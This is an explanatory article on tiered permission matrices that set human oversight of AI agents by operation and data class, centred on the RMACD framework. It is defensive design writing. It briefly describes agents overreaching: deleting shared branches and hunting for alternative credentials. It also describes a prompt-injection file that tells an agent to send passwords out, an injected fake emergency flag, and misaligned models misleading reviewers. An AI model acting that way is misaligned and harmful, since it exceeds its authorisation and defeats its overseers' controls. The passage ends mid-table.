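# Tiered permission matrices for AI agents: setting oversight by operation and data sensitivity

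## Background: access control, data classification and agents that act

A tiered permission matrix is a table in which an organisation sets how much human oversight an AI agent's actions need. The rows are operations, such as reading or deleting, and the columns are classes of data, from public to restricted. Each cell sets the level of oversight for one operation on one class of data. The levels range from automatic, where the agent may act without human review, to prohibited, where it may not act. The six-level version comes from the RMACD Framework (read, move, add, change, delete), a specification that Kash Kashyap published in January 2026 for companies that let agents work on their IT systems.

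Suppose a company's support agent, while clearing out storage, asks to delete a file on a customer who left six years ago. The company should already have answered Kashyap's question, "What can this agent do, to what data, with what oversight?" Most firms would classify a customer's record as confidential. The RMACD table requires elevated approval for deleting confidential data, so someone with more authority than the usual approver, or more than one person, must agree first. The agent could read the company's public price list without approval.

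The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook that draws on work with member organisations, reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do.

### Agents, tool calls and enforcement points

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model with software tools through which it can act. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, uses the word in much this sense. When the model's output includes a request to run a tool, known as a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool, for example to open a file or send an email. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces its next request. Because the model does not run the tool itself, software outside the model can check each tool call before the tool runs. The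 software that makes this check is the enforcement point.

To delete the old customer file, the model would issue a call naming the delete tool and the file. The enforcement point would receive the call before the storage system does, look up the tool's operation and the file's label, and find the corresponding cell in the matrix. It would then run the call, hold it for a person or block it. The RMACD Framework comes with a software library for the lookup, but Kashyap describes the framework as a specification, and each organisation has to build the holding and blocking into its own agent software.

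An instruction such as "never delete customer files" reaches the model as text, along with the user's request and the contents of every document the agent has opened, and all of this text affects the model's output. Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". In their classification, systems with no check outside the model rely on "best-effort compliance from the agent". Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so an instruction that works once may fail later. Instructions take much less work than checks outside the model, and they are still worth writing because they should make bad requests rarer, but they can't stop a request once the model has issued it. Twelve of the 21 systems in the survey use ordinary code or a question to the user for enforcement, rather than a language model.

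### From the access matrix to graded answers

Operating system designers faced a version of this problem more than fifty years ago, when several users began to share one computer. They first aimed to protect users from one another's malice or error, and Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, observed that the same reasons apply equally to programs. His model has a set of objects that need protection, such as files, and a set of "domains", the contexts in which programs run. An access matrix has a row for each domain and a column for each object. The entry in row d and column x, written A(d, x), is a set of rights, such as {read, write}. A request from d to perform r on x succeeds if r is in A(d, x) and fails otherwise. In Lampson's example, the program that manages files is an early enforcement point, which looks up the entry when a read request arrives and refuses the read if the right is missing.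 It can trust the lookup because the system supplies the requester's identity, which the requester cannot forge.

Later writers mostly say "subject" where Lampson said "domain". *Models of OS Protection* (Cohen, 1990) describes subjects as active things, such as people and the programs that act for them, and objects as passive things, such as files and disks. An AI agent is a subject in this sense, though an unusually unpredictable one.

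Few organisations fill in such a matrix one person at a time. Role-based access control attaches rights to jobs, so a payroll clerk receives the rights of that job when hired and loses them when leaving. Attribute-based access control grants or refuses each request based on properties of the requester, the data and the circumstances. For example, a nurse may open a record if the patient is on her ward and her shift has started.

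In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. One is least privilege, under which every program and user has only the rights needed for the job, which limits the damage from an accident. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, a guide for staff who deploy agents, applies this principle by recommending the lowest autonomy that meets the need and narrow credentials issued to the agent itself. Another principle is fail-safe defaults, under which access is refused unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this approach because its errors are easier to detect. When a mistake blocks legitimate access, someone complains, but when a system lists only what is forbidden, a mistake can allow access that nobody notices in normal use. For an agent, the principle implies that using an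 unlabeled file or an unclassified tool should require a person's approval.

Complete mediation, another of the eight, requires a check on every access to every object. This matters for agents because an agent with a command line can often delete a file without using the delete tool, so a policy that covers only that tool would not prevent the deletion.

In all of these schemes, a request is either allowed or denied. A tiered matrix instead gives a level of oversight. For example, M(delete, confidential) = elevated approval, where M(o, c) is the cell for operation o and data class c. The rows list operations, not the subjects making requests as in Lampson's matrix. To account for the subject, an organisation writes a separate profile for each type of agent. A sample profile for a monitoring agent in the RMACD Framework permits only reading, capped at 100 queries a minute.

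Saltzer and Schroeder described a precedent for graded answers that discussions of agents seldom mention. They used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before access, so that a person has the opportunity to judge whether the access is necessary. When someone tries to change who may use a file, for example, the system might log the name of whoever made the change, delay the change for a day, hold it until a second person attempts the same change, or wait for one designated person to signal approval. They added that a system could apply such rules to every access to a file, and that designers had so far done little with the idea.

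### Data classification

The columns of the matrix depend on data classification, which an organisation has to do before it deploys any agent. *Open for Public Comment* (2023), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data classification as the process an organisation uses to characterise its data assets with persistent labels. A matrix needs persistent labels because the enforcement point has to find a label on the file when an agent makes a request.

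Armed forces have long ranked documents by secrecy, and computer scientists built multilevel security on those ranks. Civilian organisations often use four tiers: public data, which anyone may see; internal data, for staff in general; confidential data, for those whose work requires it; and restricted data, such as health records or encryption keys, for very few. The University of Maine System's *Data Classification* policy uses these four names and treats all non-public data as sensitive. UNC Charlotte's *Standard for Information Classification* numbers nearly the same tiers from 0 to 3 and sets stricter security requirements for each higher tier. However, according to Amazon Web Services' guide *Data classification models and schemes*, there is no single formula, and commercial schemes can have as few as two tiers.

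A single label per file can hide differences between kinds of harm. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004), the NIST standard usually cited as FIPS 199, requires US federal agencies to give their information three separate ratings. These cover the harm expected from unauthorised disclosure (confidentiality), unauthorised modification or destruction (integrity), and loss of access (availability). Each rating is low if the expected harm is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic.

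The same data can need different levels of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital's web page with its emergency telephone number is public, but a wrong digit could do grave harm. Leaking the old customer file could be embarrassing, but losing it may not matter much unless the law requires the company to keep it. The delete row of a matrix depends on integrity and availability, so a label based only on confidentiality is a poor guide for it. The University of Maine System largely avoids this problem by basing its single label on all three. A company that wants to use a tiered matrix should first find out what its existing labels measure.

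### The six levels

The level names below follow the RMACD Framework's software library, except that the library calls the first level "autonomous". The levels differ in who does what, and when.

| Level | Before the action | While it runs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody has to do anything | The agent carries on | No record beyond the system's ordinary ones |
| Logged | Nobody has to do anything | Software records the action | Staff can examine the record |
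| Notification | Nobody has to agree | Software alerts a named person | That person can investigate and, where possible, undo the action |
| Approval | The call waits for an approver to allow or refuse it | The action runs only after a yes | The record includes the decision |
| Elevated approval | The call waits for someone with more authority, or for more than one person | The action runs only after every necessary yes | The record names each approver |
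| Prohibited | The enforcement point blocks the call | Nothing runs | The record shows the attempt |

The largest step is from notification to approval. Up to notification, the agent acts without anyone's consent, and people can only discover the action and repair the damage. That may be enough if the agent deletes a file that has a good backup, but if there is no backup, the notification comes too late to save the file.

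A programmer used to yes-or-no access control could easily skip the scheme's approval step by mistake. In one of the library's examples, an agent asks to read confidential data, and its profile requires a person's approval for that class. The library returns "allowed: true" along with a separate flag indicating that a person must approve. A programmer who checked only the first value would let the read go ahead without that approval.

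Kashyap subtitles the framework "ITIL for the Agentic Era". ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes to those services into three types. A standard change, such as a routine software update, is familiar and low in risk, so staff carry it out under an existing authorisation. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation, with more scrutiny where the risk is greater. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, cannot wait for the usual procedure and goes through a faster one. The six levels fit this practice loosely. Actions at the automatic, logged and notification levels are handled much like standard changes, under a standing rule (a permission decision that someone made in advance for a whole class of actions). The two approval levels resemble the handling of a normal change. For emergencies, the RMACD Framework's library has a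 special mode, which a company can tie to a trigger such as an incident declared by its security team.

### Four ways an action goes wrong

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about an automated reviewer for its coding agent, identifies four causes of dangerous actions. One is overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour: the agent works towards the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code project. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

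Overreach is hard to control with a permission matrix because the cells don't record what the user asked for. A deletion the user wanted falls in the same cell as one the user would have forbidden. Where the matrix requires approval, a person can supply the missing information, but at lower levels of oversight nobody does. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Every step of such a search is a read, and the RMACD table requires no approval for reads, even of restricted data.

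An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action will affect. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or another person's branch for its own. The data's label can help in these cases because it does not depend on what the agent believes.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output to divert an agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send a project's stored passwords to a web address for "validation". A check on the action need not detect the planted instruction, because sending passwords to an outside address should be blocked whatever prompted it.

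The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the first half of 2026 that it did not see this in practice in the models of that time. Such a model might conceal its reasoning, but to delete the customer file it would still have to issue a tool call, which the enforcement point would receive like any other. The agent's explanation of the call could still mislead a reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated reviewer judges an action, so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision. A human approver who reads only the agent's summary of a planned action lacks this protection.

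## The RMACD matrix, cell by cell

The RMACD Framework, which Kashyap published in January 2026, sets an oversight level for each of the twenty combinations of five operations and four data classes. Its licence lets anyone use and adapt the work with attribution, so a company can adopt the levels unchanged or use them as a first draft. The table below follows version 1.2 and adds numbers to Kashyap's level names, from 0 for automatic to 5 for prohibited, to make the levels easier to compare.

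| | Public | Internal | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic (0) | Automatic (0) | Logged (1) | Notification (2) |
| Move | Automatic (0) | Notification (2) | Approval (3) | Elevated approval (4) |
| Add | Notification (2) | Approval (3) | Elevated approval (4) | Elevated approval (4) |
| Change | Approval (3) | Approval (3) | Elevated approval (4) | Prohibited (5) |
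| Delete | Approval (3) | Elevated approval (4) | Elevated approval (4) | Prohibited (5) |

Three cells are automatic, one is logged, three require notification, five require approval, six require elevated approval and two are prohibited. An agent can act without waiting in 7 cells, has to wait for a person in 11, and can never act in the other 2. The share of an agent's actions that need approval may be far from 11 in 20, because most agents use some cells much more than others. For example, a monitoring agent that only reads will never have to wait.

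### Why the rows are in this order

Kashyap gives each operation a risk rating that doesn't depend on the data.

| Operation | What it covers | Effect | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Observing, querying, analysing | No change to the system | Near-zero |
| Move | Relocating, transferring | Reversible | Low to medium |
| Add | Creating, provisioning | Something new exists | Medium |
| Change | Modifying, updating | Something that existed is different | High |
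| Delete | Removing, destroying | Potentially irreversible | Critical |

The ratings roughly track how hard an action is to undo. A read leaves nothing to undo. Staff can put a moved file back, and they can usually remove an unwanted server. They need the old value to reverse a change and a backup to reverse a deletion. This order is sensible for an IT department, whose worst problems tend to be lost data and broken systems.

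The ranking of operations by risk fits disclosure less well. Opening a file of health records changes nothing, so it rates as near-zero risk, but the contents are now in the text the model works from and could end up in an email. The data-sensitivity columns partly correct for this by requiring a notification when an agent reads restricted data, although the alert comes after the agent has read the file. Moves have a similar problem. Moving a file between two internal folders is easy to reverse, but moving it to a supplier's server may not be, because the supplier can keep a copy.

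An agent can also achieve nearly the same result with operations from different rows. Deleting an internal file needs elevated approval, but overwriting it with a blank page counts as a change and needs only ordinary approval. Moving it to a recycle bin that empties itself after thirty days needs only notification, if the company counts that as a move. A company can prevent most of these workarounds by classifying each tool by the worst result it can produce, so that moving a file to the recycle bin counts as deletion.

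Some common actions have no obvious row. Sending an email or making a payment could count as an addition or a change, and running a program could be any of the five operations. Other published schemes divide actions differently, but a company that uses RMACD has to decide for itself which row these actions belong in before it can look them up.

### Kashyap's case for the design

Kashyap starts from the ITIL practice of giving riskier changes more scrutiny. The framework adds human oversight and data sensitivity to ordinary permissions. Kashyap makes data sensitivity optional so that companies without a classification scheme can still use the rest.

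Singapore's IMDA, the government agency responsible for media and digital industries, gives some support to this approach in its governance framework for agents. It calls two of agents' abilities "double-edged swords": accessing sensitive data and changing their environment, such as by updating a customer database or making a payment. These correspond closely to RMACD's columns and rows, respectively. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", so an organisation must choose which actions people review.

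This is a good argument for grading oversight, but it does little to justify these particular twenty levels. Kashyap's overview of the framework reports no trial of the table. The overview rates the operations and names the data classes but doesn't explain how the two together determine a level, so anyone adjusting a cell has to infer the reasoning from the table.

### How strictness rises across the table

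The numbers never fall along a row from public to restricted or down a column from read to delete. In symbols, M(o, c) ≤ M(o′, c′) whenever operation o′ is at least as far down the table as o and data class c′ is at least as sensitive as c.

Because of this property, staff who can't decide whether a document is confidential or restricted can choose restricted and be sure that oversight won't fall. Comparing an edited cell with its neighbours also quickly exposes edits that break the property. Suppose a manager lowers the cell for deleting internal data from elevated approval to notification. The cell above it, for changing internal data, still requires approval, so the agent would need a person's consent to correct a file but not to destroy it.

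As data become more sensitive, an agent must wait for a person's consent for more operations. With public data, it must wait before changes and deletions. With internal data, it must also wait before additions, and with confidential or restricted data, it must wait before everything except reads. Reads never need consent, and changes and deletions always do where the matrix allows them at all. Moves and additions are therefore the only operations for which the need for consent depends on the data label.

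A company with unreliable labels can use the matrix to decide which labeling errors to fix first. If someone labels a confidential file as internal, the agent can move it and merely notify staff, when a person should have approved the move beforehand. Changes and deletions still need approval after the same error, though a change can go to a more junior approver. The more serious error for those two operations is labeling restricted data as anything lower, because a person can then approve an action that the matrix would have blocked.

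The levels come close to a simple sum. Give the operations 0 to 4 points and the data classes 0 to 3, and add the two. Every cell with a total of 0 or 1 is automatic, every cell with 5 needs elevated approval, and the one cell with 7 is prohibited. The totals in between are less regular:

- At 4 points, moving restricted data and adding confidential data need elevated approval, while changing internal data and deleting public data need only approval.
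- At 6 points, changing restricted data is prohibited, while deleting confidential data is possible with elevated approval.
- At 2 and 3 points, reads get a lower level than other operations with the same total.

So Kashyap seems to have given data sensitivity slightly more weight than the operation, except for reads. A company might reasonably prefer the opposite. For example, a firm that takes orders through its public website might care more about an agent deleting a public page than about it adding an entry to a confidential file, but the table requires a more senior approver for the new entry.

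### Profiles and the evaluator

A company applies the table with software that compares each tool call with the agent's profile. The RMACD Framework's Python library is the reference implementation of this comparison. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, lists versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 as released a little over an hour apart on 11 May 2026. Programmers usually take a version number below 1.0 to mean that updates may still break programs built on the software, so a company that adopts the library should keep to one version and test any update before switching to it.

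A profile is a short structured text file. The sample profile for the monitoring agent, called Observer, contains an identifier, a name, the variant of the framework it follows, a list of permitted operations and two constraints. One constraint lists the environments where the agent may work: development, where programmers write software; staging, where they rehearse a release; and production, which serves real users. The other caps the agent at 100 queries a minute. This stops it from flooding a database but still allows 144,000 queries a day, so the cap offers little protection against slow copying of data.

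The library can check a profile's format and print the full resulting matrix. A manager should look at that printout before the agent goes live, since a correctly formatted profile can still contain a bad decision.

When the agent issues a tool call, the company's software passes the evaluator up to three things: the operation, as one of five letters; the data classification; and an optional context, which the library's examples use to report an emergency. The evaluator compares them with the profile and returns a decision with nine fields. Two repeat the operation and the data class. The others give:

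- whether the profile permits the operation
- the level of oversight
- whether a person must approve
- whether someone must receive a notification
- the reason for any block
- the constraints that the evaluator checked
- whether emergency mode is active

The evaluator relies on the calling software's description of the operation and the data, without inspecting the file or the tool. If that software describes a deletion as a read, or a customer database as public, the evaluator applies the rule for reads or for public data. The library only returns a decision, and the company's own enforcement point has to act on it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* also separates evaluation from enforcement, but its design includes adapters that enforce the policy inside agent software at run time.

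### The tool registry

Someone has to assign each tool a letter, and the library stores these assignments in a registry. Each entry gives the tool's name and description, its operation, the class of data it can reach and the level of oversight it requires. In one example, a database query tool has the letter R, access to confidential data and the level "logged", which matches the table's cell for reading confidential data. The software can then use the registry to check whether an agent that may read and move confidential data is allowed to use the tool, and the result includes a reason.

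The registry entry describes the tool as running "read-only database queries", but the description doesn't enforce that. Most database languages use the same channel to read and delete records, so the company should also give the tool a database account that can only read. The database will then reject any mistaken or malicious query that tries to change or delete records, even if the registry is wrong about the tool.

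The registry can also classify tools automatically when they arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The example is a file-reading tool whose listed operations are "read" and "list". Automatic classification saves work for a company with hundreds of tools, but it starts from information supplied by the tool's maker, which could be wrong if the maker is careless or hostile. It would be prudent for a person to check every tool automatically classified as a read, because reads get the least oversight.

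Another function takes a list of tools an agent will use together and returns a total risk score out of ten, along with the highest-ranked operation among them. The example combines saving code, deploying it to servers and posting a message to a chat channel. The total could help a company compare planned workflows, but the library's guide doesn't explain how it is calculated or how it relates to the six levels.

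### Emergency escalation

Some incidents require the actions that the table restricts most. If an attacker steals an encryption key, the company must replace it quickly, but encryption keys are restricted data and the table prohibits agents from changing them. During an attack on other systems, an agent may need to change confidential settings while no senior approver is awake.

In the library's example, an incident-response agent requests permission to change confidential data after the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, has declared an incident. The calling program reports to the evaluator that an emergency is active and what triggered it. The decision includes a field showing whether emergency mode applied.

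The example ends without giving the resulting level of oversight. The guide also doesn't specify whether an emergency can unlock a prohibited cell or when emergency mode ends. These gaps are serious because the feature could suspend the normal rules. The evaluator also accepts the emergency flag from whatever program calls it. If the agent can influence that program, a planted instruction that declares an emergency could loosen the agent's limits. A company should take the flag directly from its incident system, give it an expiry time and give the agent no access to either.

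### An IT support agent at work

Suppose an employee reports that her email keeps failing. The company's support agent reads the mail server's error log, opens a ticket and corrects a setting on the server. Later that day it deletes the account of someone who has left the company. The log, the ticket and the setting are internal data. The account holds years of personal correspondence, so the company has labeled it confidential. If the agent's profile follows the standard table, the results are as follows.

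| Action | Cell | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | Read, internal | Automatic |
| Open a ticket | Add, internal | Approval |
| Correct the setting | Change, internal | Approval |
| Delete the account | Delete, confidential | Elevated approval |

The first and last results seem right, but the one for tickets is odd. Opening a ticket is among the most harmless things a support agent does, yet the table gives it the same level as altering a mail server. If the agent handles 100 reports a day, changes a setting for 10 of them and deletes one account, then 111 actions a day wait for a person, and 100 of them are tickets. At a minute each, the tickets take 100 minutes of somebody's day, and the few requests that deserve thought are mixed in with them.

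Lowering the cell for adding internal data to notification in this agent's profile would leave only 11 actions a day waiting, but it could also let the agent create a user account, perhaps one with an administrator's powers, without approval. Creating an account is an addition, and a company might well label its staff directory internal. The table would still pass the comparison with neighbouring cells.

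The company could get around this with the tool registry, which sets a required level for each tool. It could lower the cell to notification and register the account-creation tool at approval. The library's guide doesn't specify which level takes precedence, so the company would have to make its own software apply the stricter one, and should test that it does.

Labels can also change the outcome for the server setting. If the setting is in a file that also contains a password, the company may label the whole file restricted, and the table then prohibits the agent from correcting the setting. Staff would have to fix these faults by hand. Storing passwords separately would let the agent correct the setting under ordinary approval, without exposing the passwords when it opens the file.

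Disabling the departed employee's account before deleting it would be safer, because staff can re-enable it if a colleague later needs the correspondence. But disabling counts as a change, and changing a confidential account needs elevated approval, the same level as deleting it. The table therefore gives the agent's operators no reason to prefer the reversible option. A company could create one by lowering the cell for changing confidential data to approval, but the lower level would also apply to every other confidential record the agent can change. Again, a separate level for the tool that disables accounts would be more precise, but the company would have to lower the cell and register its other tools for changing confidential data at elevated approval.

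### Two smaller variants

Kashyap's overview recommends the full table for regulated industries and organisations with mature data governance. For organisations without formal data classification, it offers a two-dimensional model, which keeps the operations and the levels of oversight but drops the data classes. Kashyap's instructions for adopting RMACD are to first assess how mature the organisation's data classification is, then choose between the models.

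Without data classes, the support agent would have one level for all changes, whether it corrected a mail setting or altered the payroll. A level strict enough for the payroll would delay changes to mail settings, and a looser one would put the payroll at risk. The company can reduce this problem by using environments as a rough substitute for data labels. For example, one profile might let an agent change and delete things in development, while another lets it only read in production. This works well when real customer data never enters development, but many companies test their software on copies of real data.

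The library supports another variant, which Kashyap sets out in an appendix to the specification. It keeps the data classes and drops the operations. It is for organisations that control risk mainly through data sensitivity and already govern operations with another system, such as role-based access control or data loss prevention software, which blocks sensitive data from leaving. The evaluator still accepts an operation but treats it as information only.

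The library's sample profile for this variant is for a support agent. Access to public data is automatic, access to internal data is logged, access to confidential data requires approval, and access to restricted data is prohibited. The same agent would be subject to quite different rules under the two designs.

| Action | Full table | Sample profile without operations |
|---|---|---|
| Read an internal log | Automatic | Logged |
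| Read a confidential record | Logged | Approval |
| Read a restricted record | Notification | Prohibited |
| Change an internal setting | Approval | Logged |
| Delete a public page | Approval | Automatic |
| Delete an internal file | Elevated approval | Logged |
| Delete a confidential account | Elevated approval | Approval |

The sample profile is stricter about reading and looser about changing and deleting. That suits an agent that answers questions from stored documents and has no tools for altering them, because the main danger is disclosure. Using this profile alone for an agent with a delete tool would be reckless, since the agent could delete internal files and leave only a log entry. The other system has to prevent that, and the company should confirm that it does before dropping the operations from its matrix.

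### Points that remain unclear

Kashyap's overview and the library's guide don't specify whether automatic actions are recorded. Because "logged" is a separate, higher level, a reader would naturally conclude that automatic actions leave no record of their own. The evaluator's decision has fields for notification and approval but none for logging, so a programmer has to infer the need for a log entry from the level's name. If the agent in the example read a thousand internal documents and some later appeared online, investigators would depend on whatever the file server recorded. Recording every tool call takes few resources, and a company has good reason to do it. "Logged" could then mean that somebody regularly reviews the entries, which would distinguish it from the automatic level.

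Elevated approval is the most common level in the table, with six cells, but it is poorly specified. The two documents don't name the role that grants it or set the number of people who must agree. The field that shows whether a person must approve can only be true or false, so a program must also read the level to distinguish elevated from ordinary approval, and no field identifies the approver. In a small company, the same administrator might grant both kinds, and the six cells would then offer no more protection than ordinary approval.

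A record of the approval may also prove less than it appears to. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal at the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes human approval as typically a click in a workflow tool, recorded in a database that the approval system's operator controls and can alter. The draft proposes evidence that ties a particular approver's cryptographic key to a particular action and that an outside auditor could check even after the approval service has shut down.

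In one of the draft's examples, a fraudster takes over or imitates a business email account and gets someone to change a payee's bank details. The session is valid and the change goes through an approved channel, so session checks don't detect the fraud. An approver who sees only that an agent is asking to "change confidential data" would be no more likely to notice it. The request needs to show the payee's old and new account numbers, and the approval should apply only to that change.

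It is also unclear which label applies when an action involves more than one class of data. The evaluator takes a single classification, but a move has a source and a destination. If an agent moves a confidential file to a public folder, the source label requires approval, while the destination label permits the move automatically. Using the more sensitive label would be cautious, but the evaluator would still treat a move to another confidential folder the same as a move to the public website, although the second would be far more harmful. A company could avoid this by treating any move to a less protected place as a separate kind of action with its own level.

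## Other published schemes and where they disagree

Other designers have divided agents' actions differently from RMACD, and some have replaced the data classes too. A matrix for corporate security teams, published in August 2026, sorts actions into read, write, send, spend and delete. Send covers any message that leaves the team running the agent. Spend covers any commitment of money, credits or computing quota.

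### A row for each workflow

The security-team matrix has one row for each workflow, such as removing old firewall rules, which control what traffic may enter a network. In each row, a manager gives every class of action one of five levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the agent recommends or drafts, and a person acts.
- **Supervised:** the agent acts once a person has approved the action.
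- **Conditional:** the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **Independent:** the agent acts alone, and a person audits its work afterwards.

The supervised level corresponds to RMACD's approval level, and the independent level is close to its logged level. RMACD has no equivalent of the conditional level, which can limit the size of an action. For example, an agent might be allowed to disconnect up to five workstations from the network during an attack but need a person's approval for a sixth.

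Each row also names a person who answers for the agent's actions, and only that person can give the agent more freedom. The row lists the remaining risks, the events that reopen the decision and an expiry date. After that date, every class above supervised drops to supervised until the named person renews the row. Even reads then wait for approval, which could halt an agent that makes thousands of reads a day, so a company using this rule should send reminders well in advance.

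To distinguish a write from a delete, staff list every change the action makes. The action is a write if the agent could reverse all of them in the same system, with its existing authority and without a saved copy; otherwise it is a delete. Backups don't count because they may be missing or out of date. Disabling an account is a write because the agent can enable it again. Stopping a program is a delete because the contents of its memory are lost, even if the program restarts.

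This test would fix two problems with RMACD's rows. Disabling the departed employee's account would be a write, so it could have a lower level than deleting the account. Overwriting a file with a blank page would be a delete, because the agent couldn't restore the text without a copy. Taken literally, though, the test would also make many ordinary edits deletions. Editing a support ticket is a write in the matrix, but the edit can replace text that survives only in the ticket's history, which is a saved copy.

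An action that falls into several classes gets the lowest level of autonomy that any of them allows. If an agent can change a system on its own but needs approval to send messages, a command that does both needs approval. In RMACD's terms, an action that touches two cells would get the stricter of their levels, max(M(o₁, c₁), M(o₂, c₂)). If staff can't predict what a piece of code will do, a person has to inspect and approve each run.

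### AWS's four scopes and Huang's nine

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies whole agents instead of single actions. It has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings. In scope 1, the agent can only look at calendars and suggest a time. In scope 2, it sends the invitation after the user approves. In scope 3, it books the best time without asking for approval. In scope 4, it learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday and books the session, though nobody asked it to.

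AWS distinguishes agency, the range of actions an agent may take, from autonomy, its freedom to act without human involvement. However, the two rise together across its four scopes, from none to limited, high and full. AWS mentions an agent that can do many things but needs approval for each, yet no scope combines high agency with low autonomy.

Huang (2025) criticises this single scale in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang's grid separates the two dimensions, with three rows for access (read-only, write-only, and read and write) and three columns for independence (low, medium and high). Huang also objects to AWS's label "no agency" for read-only agents, because such an agent can still choose what to query and gather sensitive data in bulk.

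Huang scores each agent by multiplying its row number by its column number. A fraud-detection agent that only reads but works without approval scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for each change scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang describes the fraud-detection agent as the less risky of the two. That may be true for damage to data, and the score may be a better guide to leaks, but a single number can't capture both risks.

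Deletion falls under writing in this grid, so drafting a document and destroying a database are in the same row. The grid is too coarse for setting permissions, but it is useful for planning how to introduce an agent. Huang recommends starting every agent with read-only access and close supervision, and observing it for 30 to 90 days. The company can then expand either the agent's powers or its independence, but not both at once.

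### Sorting actions by their consequences

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* grades individual actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with a notification, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS argues that uniform oversight either slows routine work or lets serious mistakes through. It also recommends a time limit on each approval request, so that an absent reviewer doesn't leave the agent waiting indefinitely.

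The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes five tiers. Reading and local edits are automatic, and changes to shared drafts trigger a notification. Emails, grades and software releases need approval of the exact action. Deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. In the lecture's sample code, an approval expires after 15 minutes and becomes invalid if any detail of the action changes.

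IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists risk factors instead of setting out a fixed table. Some affect how much harm a failure would do, including access to sensitive data and the reversibility of the agent's actions. Others affect how likely a failure is, such as the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted websites. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. It recommends approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments.

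One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a business automation company that sorted its own IT tickets into three tiers. Staff scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether they could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

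In the Dayos scheme, an action's tier can depend on how it is described. "Access requests" are in the automated tier, but "permission modifications" are in the tier that the agent may not touch. Granting access usually means modifying a permission, so staff need a more precise rule than these names provide. A busy company might also misuse the question about review. If nobody can realistically check an action, that is a reason to keep the agent away from it, but the company might use it as an excuse to skip the check.

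### Two systems in use

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a system that controls more than 20 agents working on a cloud provider's networks. Its matrix has a row for each type of actor, including people and agents, and a column for each type of service. Agents may read and write monitoring data and office systems, subject to each tool's rules. They may only read the core platform, and they may not connect directly to network devices.

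Riskier changes require more authority. For a configuration change, an agent must hand the work to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people wrote and tested in advance. Changes to production systems need approval from several people, and agents cannot start that process. Malik and colleagues argue that an actor whose behaviour varies between runs should never authorise its own high-risk actions, however good its record.

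That argument is incomplete, because an agent that requests approval still leaves the decision to people. A better reason for the ban is that it prevents a faulty or hijacked agent from flooding senior staff with requests or choosing a moment when they are distracted. Under RMACD's elevated approval level, the agent's own tool call triggers the request, which this system forbids.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at about 450 agent operations daily. These are good results for an enforcement point, but they don't show whether the writes it allowed were correct.

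*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. The system has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes; at "approve", it needs confirmation for riskier actions; and at "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", and the developers have not moved any class of action to "autopilot".

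By default, the agent can read logs and edit the user's project files freely. Writing elsewhere in the user's home directory always needs confirmation, because the agent could otherwise edit its own settings and loosen its permissions. Submitting a workflow, which starts the computation, needs confirmation even if the user has turned it off for routine commands. Submitting a workflow resembles spending money in that a single submission can use a lot of shared computing time. One gravitational-wave analysis ran 350 jobs.

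Requiring approval didn't prevent quick work in one of Thareja and colleagues' cases, a reconstruction of the M87 black hole images. After two failed runs, the agent found that three software packages were missing and rebuilt them with the user's approval. The next run completed all 55 jobs, less than an hour after the first failure. Thareja and colleagues say that autonomy must follow evidence, so they would want proof that agents can reliably resubmit repaired workflows before letting them do so unattended. The system can collect feedback for this purpose, but they had none to evaluate when they wrote. Most users so far have been the developers and their collaborators.

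### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What sets the level | Kinds of action | Levels | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
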